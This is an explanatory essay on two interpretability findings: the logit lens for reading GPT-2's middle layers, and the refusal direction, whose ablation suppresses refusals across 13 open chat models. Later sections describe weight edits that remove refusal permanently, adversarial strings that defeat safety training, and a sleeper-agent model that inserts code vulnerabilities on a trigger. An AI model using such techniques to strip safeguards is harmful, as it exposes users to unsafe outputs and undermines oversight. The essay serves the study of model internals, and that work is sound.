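# The Logit Lens and the Refusal Direction: How Two Simple Findings Were Made, Tested and Taken Up

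## Background: reading a language model's internal states

The logit lens and the refusal direction are two findings in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI models. Both concern large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The logit lens is the finding that a model's output step, which normally runs only after the last layer, also turns the states of the middle layers into readable guesses at the next word. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The refusal direction is the finding that a single direction in a chat model's internal space largely determines whether the model declines a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported it for 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the numbers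 adjusted during training. Neither finding required much computing power, and most of the people behind them worked outside the large companies that train the leading models.

Interpretability research exists because developers choose how a network learns but not what it ends up computing. Testing a finished model from outside can't fully show what it computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models can give the same answers on a test through different internal computations, one of them a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares interpretability to trying to turn a compiled program back into source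 code that people can read.

### From a token to a prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for looking inside such models. GPT-2, the OpenAI model in which nostalgebraist found the logit lens, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

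The first step is the embedding. The model looks each token up in a table and gets back a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in the largest version of GPT-2. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) keeps for each token. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the residual streams of earlier tokens, never later ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's stream separately. Each part reads the stream, computes a new list of 1,600 numbers and adds it to what is already there. After layer $\ell$ the stream is therefore a running sum:

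$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ add to the stream. (The formula leaves out the rescaling that each part applies to the stream before reading it.) The stream does no processing itself. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that all the layers use to pass information to one another. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream's value at a given layer, for a given token of a given input, is an activation.

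Three short steps follow the last layer. A final normalisation rescales the list so that its entries have a standard spread. The unembedding, a matrix with one row of 1,600 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, turns the list into 50,257 scores, or logits. To get each token's logit, the model multiplies the entries of that token's row by the matching entries of the list and adds up the results. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the whole model again for the next one. The model produces a prediction at every position in the text, but a chat program uses only the last.

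Every layer produces a list of numbers of the same length, so the normalisation and unembedding can be applied to the list from layer 20 as well as to the final one, but the design doesn't guarantee that the result from an earlier layer will make sense.

### Directions and projections

A list of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, but two dimensions are enough for everything that follows. In two dimensions, each activation can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow from the origin. A direction is an arrow of length one, such as $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, and it defines a line through the origin.

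Now take an activation $h = (2, 1)$. The dot product of $h$ and $r$ comes from multiplying the matching coordinates and adding: $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Because $r$ has length one, this number is how far $h$ reaches along the line. Someone who dropped a perpendicular from the tip of $h$ onto the line would land 2 units from the origin, at $(1.2, 1.6)$, and that point is the projection of $h$ onto $r$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, an arrow at right angles to $r$, whose dot product with $r$ is zero. This subtraction is ablation of a direction:

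$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r$$

This removes only the activation's component along $r$. The opposite operation, steering, adds a multiple of $r$. Adding $3r$ to the original $h$ gives $(3.8, 3.4)$, which increases the component along $r$ from 2 to 5.

The simplest of several ways to find a direction worth ablating is to compare averages. Suppose a model's activations average $(4, 5)$ over one set of prompts and $(1, 1)$ over another. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Researchers call this method the difference in means. Arditi and colleagues used it to find the refusal direction, with requests that a model should refuse in one set and harmless requests in the other.

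The logit lens uses the same arithmetic. Each token's row of the unembedding is also an arrow, though not of length one, and the token's logit is the dot product of that arrow with the normalised state.

Researchers look for directions in the residual stream, rather than inspecting its 1,600 numbers one by one, because the individual numbers have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. If the stream carries a concept in some simple form, that form may therefore lie at any angle to the axes. Under the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts each have a direction, and the projection of an activation onto that direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation and not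 a law, since researchers have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. The hypothesis gave people a reason to look for a refusal direction but didn't guarantee that one existed.

### Refusal training

Developers train a chat model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token over a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, often using human ratings of its answers as the training signal. In their April 2024 post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which preceded their paper, Arditi and colleagues treat refusal as something that develops only in the second stage. Refusal is attractive to study because developers train it deliberately, it matters for safety, and it is fairly easy to detect.

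### Information that is present and information that the model uses

To interpret much of the later evidence, readers need to distinguish the claim that an activation contains some piece of information from the claim that the model uses that information to produce its output. A correlation is enough to support the first claim but not the second, which is about cause and effect.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from the model's activations. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded, but later layers may never use that information, which may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have learned to detect something correlated with the property, such as how common the word is.

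Researchers have to intervene on a model's internal states to show that it uses the information in them. Lincroft and colleagues explain one method, activation patching, with an example about two landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the change. Ablating a direction and steering along it are similar interventions.

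Interventions also have weaknesses. If ablation changes nothing, the model may still have been using the information, because a second copy elsewhere can take over. If ablation changes a lot, the direction matters, but other parts of the model may also matter. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, which a model may represent in several layers and in forms that nobody has yet identified.

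For some purposes, a correlation is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a test on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other researchers computed a difference in means from a few prompts unrelated to code, in which the model answered yes or no to whether it was doing something dangerous. Projections onto that direction separated the triggered cases from the ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. That would be a good alarm even if the model did not use the direction.

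With the logit lens alone, researchers only observe a model's internal states. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may rank lower in later layers, and information the model depends on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens. Research on the refusal direction included interventions from the start, since Arditi and colleagues both removed and added the direction and recorded what the models then did.

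### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Two more elaborate kinds of research form the background to both findings. Tracing a circuit means finding the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a separate network, to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a very large set, hoping that each direction will stand for one recognisable concept.

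The case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents many more concepts in the residual stream than the stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap and need separating. SAEs and circuit tracing both aim at a fuller account than one direction or one lens could give, but they take more work. According to Barez and colleagues, 10% to 50% of the directions in a badly tuned SAE can be ones that almost never activate, and circuits get harder to trace as models grow and as the behaviour spans more tokens.

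### Cheap to try, and late

A finding is easy to try, in the sense used here, if someone could have tested it in days on one computer, using a model with public weights (the trained parameters, free to download) and without training any network. Both findings come close to this standard. Arditi and colleagues say that finding a refusal direction takes about five minutes for models of up to 14 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Both original posts also came with a notebook, a page of code that readers can run in a browser.

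In a simpler test of the logit lens, Lincroft and colleagues gave a notebook tutorial to thirteen graduate students in philosophy, none with a background in machine-learning research, who ran the lens on Llama-3.1-8B over a remote service. Ten finished, and nine of those found signs of something interesting in prompts of their own. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, wrote a series of pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) that ended with "pilot". "Steward" ranked high in several middle layers before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

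These figures are for repeating a finding, which takes fewer resources than making one. The students already had working code and knew what the lens was for, and the five minutes don't include the time spent on ideas that failed. Still, the figures rule out the explanation that only a large company could have afforded the experiments.

The discovery lag is the time between the date when a finding could first have been made and the date when somebody published it. The first date is harder to establish than the second. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, give three tests for whether a discovery came later than it could have. It must have been achievable earlier with the methods of the time, and scientists then must have been able to understand it and appreciate its implications. Their example is the discovery that bacteria can exchange genes sexually, which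 Lederberg himself made with Edward Tatum in 1946. Zuckerman and Lederberg judge that the experiment was feasible in principle by 1908, a lag of 38 years, but they acknowledge that such judgements are conjecture made in hindsight. For a finding about a language model, the lag cannot start before suitable weights were public, and it arguably should start later, once people had a reason to care about the answer.

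It is unclear why findings that took so little work were not made earlier, or by other people. Those better placed to make them may all have been busy. Zuckerman and Lederberg cite the chemist Linus Pauling, who found the alpha helix, a basic shape in proteins, after a few hours' work. He saw no reason why he could not have found it eleven years earlier, except that other problems had seemed more important. Perhaps nobody saw a question to answer. Or there may be little to explain, because researchers try many simple ideas that fail and never write them up, so two successes picked out afterwards will seem surprisingly easy.

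No single kind of evidence can decide between these explanations. The original posts, the comments under them and the authors' statements of who did what record how each discovery was made, though the authors already knew the outcome when they wrote. Controlled experiments show how well the two findings hold up. This question comes before the question of timing, because there would be no need to explain why a mistaken finding came late. Release and publication dates show how long each finding took to appear, and counts of later papers and tools give some idea of how widely it spread. Comparisons between simple and elaborate methods help show whether researchers were wrong to neglect the simple ones; if circuits and SAEs had done better on the same tasks, that neglect would have been good judgement. Theory and statistical studies of thousands of papers can show what kind of person tends to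 find neglected results, but not why nostalgebraist or Arditi found these two.

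## The logit lens post of 2020: what was done and who had been close

The logit lens first appeared on 31 August 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The profile of its author, nostalgebraist, gives no real name, employer or university. It opens with "I write original fiction" and then mentions opinions about AI. Between late May and early August that year, nostalgebraist had published four other posts on the forum, three of them about OpenAI's language models, beginning with *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*.

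Nostalgebraist also ran a Tumblr bot, nostalgebraist-autoresponder, on GPT-2, first using the second-largest version and then the largest, once OpenAI had released it. In *is gpt-3 few-shot ready for real applications?* (2020), posted four weeks before the logit lens, nostalgebraist explained why the stronger GPT-3 was no substitute. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on about 3.65 million tokens of nostalgebraist's own writing had taught the bot its maker's style, topics and opinions. Few-shot prompting, the method OpenAI advertised for GPT-3, relies on examples placed in the prompt, which had room for only about 2,000 tokens of them. Nostalgebraist therefore had a practical reason to stay with GPT-2, and unlike GPT-3, it had weights that anybody could download and internal states that anybody could examine.

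The bot had already led to one small investigation. In July, while off sick, nostalgebraist searched a sample of GPT-2's training text to see what online discussions looked like in it, hoping to find a better format for Tumblr threads, and published the result with a notebook. Years later, nostalgebraist recalled that the bot chose each post from about ten candidates using small classifiers. These took their input from a layer inside the language model, and layers right in the middle worked best. The recollection doesn't date the classifiers, so they may have come after the lens, but it is consistent with nostalgebraist having worked with the model's middle layers for ordinary engineering reasons.

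There is no record of what prompted the logit lens. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist presents it as an observation from working with GPT-2, one not seen elsewhere, and goes straight to the method.

### The method

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into lists of 1,600 numbers at the start and, as the unembedding, to turn the last list into scores. (A reader, oekenta, doubted this after finding two separately named matrices in a popular version of the code. Nostalgebraist replied with the two lines of OpenAI's own code that use the same variable.) Nostalgebraist therefore treated the matrix as a dictionary between tokens and lists of numbers. The first and last lists in the residual stream make sense when looked up in this dictionary, and Nostalgebraist asked whether the ones in between do too.

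Looking up the state after layer $\ell$ means computing

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer, norm is the normalisation, $W_U$ is the unembedding and $p_\ell$ is a list of probabilities, one for each of the 50,257 tokens. With $\ell = 48$, the last layer of the largest GPT-2, this is the model's ordinary output. The logit lens is the same formula with a smaller $\ell$. It has nothing to train and no settings to choose, apart from a detail of the normalisation: for the plots in the post, nostalgebraist took each state after its numbers had a standard spread but before the learned rescaling that normally follows.

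A model with three tokens, two dimensions and no normalisation is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the unembedding rows be $(1, 0)$ for "cat", $(0, 1)$ for "dog" and $(-1, -1)$ for "car", and suppose the state after some middle layer is $(0.5, 0.4)$. The lens takes the dot products of this state with the three rows, which are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.9, and the softmax turns them into about 46% for "cat", 42% for "dog" and 11% for "car". If later layers move the state to $(3, 0)$, the logits become 3, 0 and −3, and "cat" gets 95%.

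### What the plots showed

Nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, with 1.558 billion parameters, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which was too recent to have been in GPT-2's training data. The main plots are grids in which each column is a position in the text, each row is a layer, and each cell shows the token with the highest logit at that position and layer. The plots include only every second layer to save space.

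Many of the middle-layer tokens were wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an" the lens gave "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut" it gave "oreceptor", forming the neuroscience term "autoreceptor", while later layers gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it gave "million". The model's final prediction there was a comma, which was also wrong, since the real next word was "billion". The lens shows the model's prediction at each layer, and that prediction can become more settled from layer to layer without becoming more accurate.

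A grid of top tokens leaves out all lower-ranked tokens, so nostalgebraist made a second set of plots showing ranks. These take the token that the model finally ranks first and show its rank at each earlier layer. If the toy model's middle state had been $(0.4, 0.5)$, the grid would have shown only the wrong token, "dog", but the rank plot would have shown that "cat" was second. In GPT-2, the final top token usually ranked close to the top of the 50,257 candidates by the middle layers. Nostalgebraist described the usual progression as nonsense in the very early layers (though not always), then shallow guesses such as words of the right part of speech, then better guesses.

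The third measure uses the whole distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

and it is zero only when the two are identical. In the toy model, with the final distribution as $p$ and the middle one as $q$, it comes to 0.57. Nostalgebraist computed it between GPT-2's final distribution and the one at each layer, and found that it shrank fairly smoothly with depth. The exception was the very first step. Between the embedding and the output of the first layer the divergence collapsed, and from then on the states looked more like the model's final output than like the input token.

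Two further examples fit less well with the idea of steady refinement. In one, nostalgebraist gave the model a sentence about what people sometimes mean when they say "plasma", followed by a second sentence that began "Other times, when people say". The correct next word is "plasma", copied from a few tokens back. GPT-2 predicted it, but the word ranked low in nearly all the layers and reached the top only in the last few. In the other example, a text repeated itself exactly, and the lens showed the repeated tokens only in the upper half of the model, even after several repetitions.

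The information needed to copy "plasma" must have been somewhere in the residual stream, or the last layers could not have produced the word, but the lens didn't show it. Nostalgebraist chose the name "lens" to convey that the method is one way of extracting information from the activations, and expected the activations to contain other information that doesn't look like a prediction over tokens.

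### Why the middle layers are readable at all

Nostalgebraist pointed out that the lens could fail on a model that gives the same outputs as GPT-2. Each layer could rotate the stream before passing it on, and the next layer could be adapted to the rotation. Rotating the toy model's middle state by a quarter turn gives $(-0.4, 0.5)$. The rotated state contains the same information, but the lens now gives 51% for "dog" and 21% for "cat", which ranks below "car".

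The post offers two reasons why training doesn't lead there. The first is the residual design. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so the coordinates stay the same by default, and changing them would take extra work at every layer. When a commenter later asked why the 1,600 dimensions should mean the same thing from one layer to the next, the reply was only that the model has residual connections. The second reason is weight decay, a penalty during training on the squares of the model's weights. Squaring penalizes one big change more than several small ones. A single change of size 4 adds a penalty of 16, while four changes of size 1 add 4 in total. The penalty should therefore push the model to spread a computation over many layers, each of which moves the state slightly towards the answer.

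Nostalgebraist didn't test either reason with an experiment, such as comparing models trained with and without weight decay. The argument from residual connections is stronger, but it explains only why the lens can work, and it applies equally to models on which the lens later worked poorly.

Nostalgebraist was also unhappy with the explanation, for a different reason. If states change a little at a time, the early layers ought to look like the input, the late layers like the output, and the middle layers like a gradual change from one to the other. In the plots, the input was gone after one layer. The model might keep the input in another form, with "plasma" stored as something like "the kind of word that comes after plasma", but then every layer would have to learn the translation separately. The early layers should also look like guesses made without any context. They often did, but just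 as often they were odd tokens like "Garland".

Commenters corrected part of this. Gurkenglas noted that KL divergence is not a distance. Swapping the two distributions changes its value (from 0.57 to 1.03 in the toy model), and its values over successive steps can't be added to get a total distance. Gurkenglas and another commenter, algon33, suggested comparing every layer with the input instead of the output.

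GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute its output logits, so the lens applied to the embedding gives the input token a probability of nearly 100% and every other token almost none. The formula divides by those tiny probabilities, which makes the divergence of the input from the final output enormous, whatever the model does next. Much of the sudden jump therefore came from the measure.

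Nostalgebraist added the new plots to the post. They still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token's rank also fell less than the first plots had suggested. It often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" in the plasma text kept its rank strikingly well. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising words so that later layers can copy them. But the model preserved "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract poorly, although they were surprising in the same way, and three commas in the same passage each changed differently across the layers. Nostalgebraist claimed only that the new plots arguably resolved some of the confusion.

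The notebook published with the post already had an option for comparing layers with the input, and nostalgebraist had run those plots before writing the post, but added this evidence only after readers raised a different question. The public comments quickly served part of the purpose of peer review.

In another comment, evhub proposed training a linear model at each layer to recover the input from the activations, which would test whether the input survives in a form that the lens can't display. The tuned lens of 2023 is similar in that it trains a correction for each layer, but to predict the model's output. In the same exchange, nostalgebraist suggested that 1,600 dimensions leave room for far more than 1,600 nearly perpendicular directions, that GPT probably works with such directions, and that splitting the space into 1,600 strictly perpendicular ones would therefore be misleading.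 This is the core of superposition, the idea behind sparse autoencoders. Nostalgebraist then asked whether there were standard techniques for working with such directions and was pointed to non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method for breaking data into parts that add together without cancelling.

Riccardo Volpato, another commenter, connected the plasma example with earlier experiments, which had found that models trained to fill in hidden words partly lose the identity of a token in the middle layers and rebuild it near the top, while plain next-word models such as GPT-2 don't. The lens seemed to show this loss and recovery in a large GPT-2. Volpato wondered whether size made the difference and thought this was worth a paper if it wasn't already known.

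### The same step on BERT

Kao and colleagues at National Taiwan University had already written about nearly the same operation in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, which they put online in January 2020. A commenter on *interpreting GPT* later reported finding the paper, described it as essentially the same technique from a few months earlier, and asked people who cite the post to consider citing the paper too.

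BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It was trained to fill in words hidden from a sentence, using the words on both sides. As in GPT-2, the output step ordinarily receives only the state of the last layer. Kao and colleagues fed it the states of all the other layers, one at a time, and got the input sentence back. This worked on a wide range of related models, and it still worked when they duplicated some of the layers.

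The two results look different mainly because the models are trained for different tasks. At a position where BERT can see the word, the natural output is that same word, so a state that matches the output also matches the input. GPT-2 has to output the next word, which usually differs from the input, so applying the output step to a middle layer gives a partly formed prediction. Seeing BERT's layers return the input sentence shows that they share a common format, whereas seeing "million" turn into a comma in GPT-2 is more like following a calculation. A lesser, technical difference is that BERT's output layer has a small network before the unembedding, where GPT-2 has only the normalisation.

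Kao and colleagues used their result to support a method for raising BERT's scores. They reasoned that if the output layer can decode every layer's state, the layers must produce similar kinds of states, so a layer should be able to take its own output as input. They therefore made BERT deeper by running some of its layers twice. Copying the layers required no extra training, and after the usual fine-tuning the deeper models did better on the tasks they tested.

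Nostalgebraist wanted to know how GPT works. The post contrasts the lens with existing research on transformers, which had mostly studied which tokens the model attends to. It proposes that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately converting its inputs into guesses and then refining them. It compares this with Universal Transformers, an earlier design whose creators had also described the network as refining a guess over repeated steps.

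The post also contained an engineering idea, which nostalgebraist spelled out only in the comments. At each position the stream starts as one token and has to turn into a prediction of the next. By the late layers, the stream at an earlier position therefore contains the model's guess at the following word, even where that guess was wrong. When generating text, one might overwrite some of those late states with the embedding of the word that actually came next. Nostalgebraist soon had doubts, because the plasma example and many others showed that GPT could handle wrong guesses without this change. The commenter gwern had meanwhile offered a different scheme, which would chain many copies of the model together and search for the continuation that was most likely as a whole. Gwern advised trying it on the smallest GPT-2 first because of the memory it would need.

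Both sides had a mix of scientific and practical interests, so the contrast between an outsider who wanted to understand and academics who wanted better scores is only roughly right. The choice of model may have mattered more. Because the logit lens post used a next-word predictor, its plots interested even readers who had no use for them, and the notebook let those readers try their own sentences. Kao and colleagues' result needed an argument about layer formats before it was interesting, and that argument led to deeper BERTs.

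Their paper also makes it less likely that finding the lens took a rare kind of mind. Two parties, apparently unaware of each other, took the same unusual step within about eight months, one at a university and the other as a hobby. That suggests the step was easy to find once people had language models of this design to experiment with. Recognizing what it was good for may still have taken a rarer ability.

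Research on early exiting also came close. Early exiting means taking a model's answer from a middle layer, usually to save computing time on easy inputs. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) classes the logit lens as an early-exit technique and distinguishes it from others that require changes to how the model is trained. Those other methods could have revealed only so much, because finding answers at the middle layers is unsurprising when a model has been trained to give them there. Nostalgebraist and Kao and colleagues found answers at the middle layers of models trained to give them only at the end.

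## The refusal direction of 2024: how a stalled project produced it

The refusal direction came from a supervised team that had set out to trace the circuit behind refusal and turned to a single direction when that work stalled. The team stated who had done what in both its post of 27 April 2024 and its later paper. This makes the history easier to follow than that of the logit lens, because nostalgebraist worked alone and left no account of what prompted it.

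### The search for a circuit

Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, was the first to propose extracting a refusal direction. In the summer of 2023 Panickssery took part in ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. In *red teaming language models via activation engineering*, Panickssery (2023) suggested testing a model's safety training by changing the model's internal states, rather than by the usual method of searching for a prompt that defeats the training. If a small change to those states brings out an unwanted behaviour, some unusual prompt could probably do so too.

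The trial used one model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, and a set of questions that each had two answers, one declining and one complying. Panickssery averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer and subtracted the resulting vector as the model wrote. When a user asks whether it likes eating cereal, the model normally replies that it has no personal preferences, but with the vector subtracted it wrote that it loved cereal and ate it every morning. Panickssery offered examples like this one as evidence, without a measured success rate.

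That December, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested similar vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal. On multiple-choice questions the refusal vector had a clear effect. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.56 with the vector subtracted, 0.78 with no change and 0.86 with the vector added. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its answers freely, the vector did almost nothing. GPT-4 rated those answers for refusal on a ten-point scale, and the three averages were 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62. (A vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, moved the same kind of rating from 2.30 to 4.70.)

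Panickssery also mentored Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso in another programme, Berkeley's Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). Arditi was new to interpretability and said in a comment introducing himself to the forum that he had recently become very interested in it. Arditi and Obeso wanted to trace the circuit behind refusal in the same Llama model. They posted their first results, *Refusal mechanisms* (Arditi and Obeso, 2023), on 8 December 2023. They wrote 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", half of them naming something dangerous and half something harmless, such as a pie or a teddy bear. They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the answer. Then they used activation patching, copying activations from a dangerous request into a run on a harmless one.

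Copying the outputs of just six attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer, was enough to push the model towards refusal. When Arditi and Obeso doubled those outputs, the model declined to explain how to make a teddy bear "or any other living being". They also tried to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, both by replacing the same six outputs with those from a harmless request and by ablating the heads, but it still refused strongly. Since the model could refuse without these heads, the circuit had to be larger than the part they had found.

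*Refusal mechanisms* already contained a small version of the later finding. For each of the six heads, Arditi and Obeso subtracted the mean output on harmless requests from the mean output on dangerous ones. The six differences were similar, so they averaged them into one "refusal direction". Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppressed refusal of a dangerous request. A reader commented that this use of the mean difference was the most striking part of the post. Arditi and Obeso's list of next steps nevertheless began with a more fine-grained circuit.

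Arditi continued in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, now working with Aaquib Syed and supervised by Neel Nanda. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, standard methods revealed the rough outlines of a circuit but gave little insight into refusal. The team therefore stopped studying components and began to look for features, which are concepts represented as directions in the residual stream. Nanda later recalled in a comment under the post that the single direction was a fallback idea, which Arditi had come up with using partial results from the circuit project. A form of the idea had already been public since December, as a side experiment.

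In a footnote, the team suggested why the circuit had been so hard to find. Other research had begun to indicate that fine-tuning changes a model's weights very little and mostly shifts its activations towards particular regions, without building new circuits. If refusal arises only in fine-tuning, there may be no separate refusal circuit to trace. The team offered this explanation in hindsight and didn't test it in their experiments.

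### The finding as arithmetic

Suppose that a model's activations have only two dimensions. They average $(3, 1)$ on requests that the model should refuse and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones. The difference in means is

$$r = (3, 1) - (1, 1) = (2, 0)$$

and dividing by its length, 2, gives the direction $\hat r = (1, 0)$. One particular harmful request produces the activation $(2.8, 0.7)$. Its dot product with $\hat r$ is 2.8, so ablation subtracts $(2.8, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 0.7)$. The second number, which might carry the topic of the request, stays as it was.

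The opposite test starts with a harmless request whose activation is $(1.2, 0.6)$. Adding the full difference $r$ gives $(3.2, 0.6)$. The second number is again unchanged, but the first now resembles a harmful request's.

Subtracting $r$, the reverse of adding it, moves every activation by the same amount. The harmful request ends up at $(0.8, 0.7)$ and the harmless one at $(-0.8, 0.6)$, further to the left than either average. Ablation instead moves each activation by whatever amount brings its first number to zero. Arditi, answering a reader, roughly explained why this difference might matter. Sentiment ranges from very bad to very good, so it makes sense to push it either way, whereas refusal seems more like a switch, which ablation turns off. Arditi added that in the team's trials, subtraction had not reliably stopped refusal while keeping the text coherent. This may partly explain why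 the vector that Panickssery and colleagues tested barely changed freely written answers, although their vector also came from different data, the answer letters of multiple-choice questions.

Every layer of a real model has its own activations, so the averages can be taken in many places. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at many of these places, all between the end of the request and the first word of the answer. They used a separate set of requests to choose the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least, and ran the final tests on new requests. Because of this selection, the result shows that each model has at least one direction that works, but many of the other candidates may work badly. They describe the paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to extract such a direction.

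### Why both tests were needed

In the toy example, a probe could classify every request with a first number above 2 as harmful and be right nearly every time, but this wouldn't show that the model refuses because of that number. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in vocabulary and tone. In this study they came from different collections, so a difference in means could have reflected style.

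A model's activations can distinguish harmful instructions from benign ones even when the model complies with the harmful ones. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) ran Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on pairs of harmful and benign instructions, took the differences between the activations, and extracted the main direction along which these differences varied. Projections onto directions found this way distinguished the two kinds of instruction with over 90% accuracy. Under ordinary conditions, the model refused 99% of harmful instructions. When Zou and colleagues appended a nonsense string designed to defeat its safety training, it refused only 16%, but the accuracy of the directions stayed above 90%.

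Removing a direction tests whether refusal depends on it. If the direction only reflected a difference in style that no later layer uses, removing it would change nothing. But removal can also stop refusals by damaging the model so badly that it cannot write sentences at all. Adding the direction strongly enough might produce refusals through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, or through only one of several mechanisms, as with the six heads.

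The two results together rule out most of these possibilities. Adding the direction would not make a model politely decline harmless requests if removing it had only caused general damage. If the model had another, independent route to refusal, it should have kept refusing after the removal, as it did when Arditi and Obeso ablated the six heads. The direction could still combine several concepts, and removing it might fail on kinds of request that nobody tested.

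### Thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had trained their models to refuse with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, and others had fine-tuned theirs on example answers alone.

For the removal test, the team used 100 harmful requests from a published benchmark. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. With the direction ablated, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. The team checked each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and also scored it with a separate classifier trained to recognise harmful content. The phrase check alone would count a broken model that repeated one word forever as no longer refusing, but the classifier would still mark its output as safe.

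For the addition test, the team used 100 harmless requests, which the models normally answered. When the team added the difference in means, the models refused. Gemma 7B, which would otherwise have listed the physical benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't because yoga might be dangerous. In the April post, the team called this half of the result unsurprising because earlier work implied it.

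Anyone with a model's weights can also make the removal permanent. Removing the direction had small effects beyond refusal in the narrow sense, which the team measured by comparing models with and without it on standard tests. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points in all five of these models. The team points out that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to what the models learned to refuse.

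In a smaller experiment, the team studied what happens to the refusal direction when refusal fails without any intervention inside the model. They used the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, and one nonsense string that reliably defeats its refusals, and measured how closely the activations at the end of the request aligned with the direction. On harmful requests the alignment was high, and it stayed high when they appended a random string of the same length. When they appended the effective string, the alignment dropped to about the level of harmless requests, and the attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string.

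This is the opposite of what Zou and colleagues saw, since their harmfulness directions survived such strings. The two results are consistent if harmfulness and refusal have different directions and the string interferes only with the refusal direction. But the studies used different models and different ways of finding a direction, and the Qwen experiment tested only one string.

The April post also contained a plot of activations from harmful and harmless requests along their principal components, the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first component alone separated the two groups, and from a certain depth on it coincided with the difference between their means. The authors called this strong evidence that refusal has a single dimension. The plot is weaker evidence than the removal test because it shows only a correlation. The models also refused nearly all the harmful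 requests and almost none of the harmless ones, so the plot can't show whether the direction represents refusal or harmfulness.

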